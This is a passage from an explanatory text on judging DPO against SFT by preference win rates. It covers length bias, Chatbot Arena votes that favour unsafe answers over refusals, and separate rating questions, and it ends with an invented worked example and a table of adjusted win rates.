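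Their alternative is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used it on Tülu 2 models trained with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO. DPO added 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points to the win rates of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models with ordinary references, and 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points with length-matched ones. Length therefore accounted for part of DPO's gain, but most of it remained. The judge was GPT-4, which may have had other preferences that matching for length does not control for.

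### Refusals and separate questions for raters

Harmful prompts can distort an overall win rate because raters may reward the model that refuses less. Movva and colleagues reversed the Chatbot Arena votes that most clearly favoured unsafe answers over refusals, then recalculated the ratings. The ratings of 16 out of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. A developer should therefore leave harmful prompts out of the win rate and report refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

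An overall preference also combines several judgements. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. The inferred reasons included clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and concision for 15%. These are a model's guesses, but they suggest that a blind trial could usefully ask raters which answer is more accurate, which is more complete, which has the better style and which is better overall.

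An answer that raters prefer can be worse on other measures. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred ones were longer but tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Raters may also call an answer accurate because they like it, so it is safer to check facts separately.

### One comparison carried through the checks

In this invented case, a developer compares DPO with SFT on only the chosen answers, using 1,000 test prompts. Blind raters prefer DPO's answers 62% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

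1. **Data audit.** The longer answer was chosen in 64% of the training pairs. When only one answer was a refusal, raters rejected it 80% of the time. The developer should therefore expect longer answers and fewer refusals from DPO.
2. **Training runs.** The SFT model had used DPO's learning rate. After separate tuning, DPO's win rate falls to 60%, and it stays within a point of that across three seeds. DPO on reversed pairs wins only 42%, so the labels matter.
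3. **Refusals.** DPO refuses 20% of the 100 harmful prompts and SFT refuses 90%. Raters prefer DPO on 78 of them, mostly because it complies. Without these prompts, DPO has 522 wins out of 900, or 58%. It also refuses fewer harmless prompts, 4% against 9%, which is a real improvement.
4. **Length.** On 450 of the harmless prompts, the two answers are about equally long, and DPO wins 53%. On the other 450, DPO's answer is much longer, and it wins 63%.
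5. **Separate questions.** Raters find the longer answers more complete. Experts check the added material and find it correct and useful on 150 prompts, where DPO wins 69%. On the other 300, where it wins 60%, the additions are padding.

To correct for the padding, the developer replaces the 60% on those 300 prompts with the 53% from the prompts where both answers were equally long. DPO's overall win rate becomes (750 × 0.53 + 150 × 0.69) ÷ 900, or about 56%.

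| Comparison | DPO's win rate | Lead over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 62% | 12 points |
| After tuning SFT separately | 60% | 10 points |
| Harmless prompts only | 58% | 8 points |
| Padding discounted | 56% | 6 points |
| Answers of equal length only | 53% | 3 points |

About half of DPO's original lead remains if useful detail counts as quality, and about a quarter if the developer gives no credit for length. This adjustment assumes that DPO would win as often on the padded prompts as on the equal-length ones, but the two sets may differ in difficulty. As a separate check, DPO trained on length-matched pairs wins 55% of comparisons on the harmless prompts, with answers about as long as SFT's. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% win rate is roughly 52% to 60% from sampling error alone, and the 3-point lead at equal length could easily be chance.
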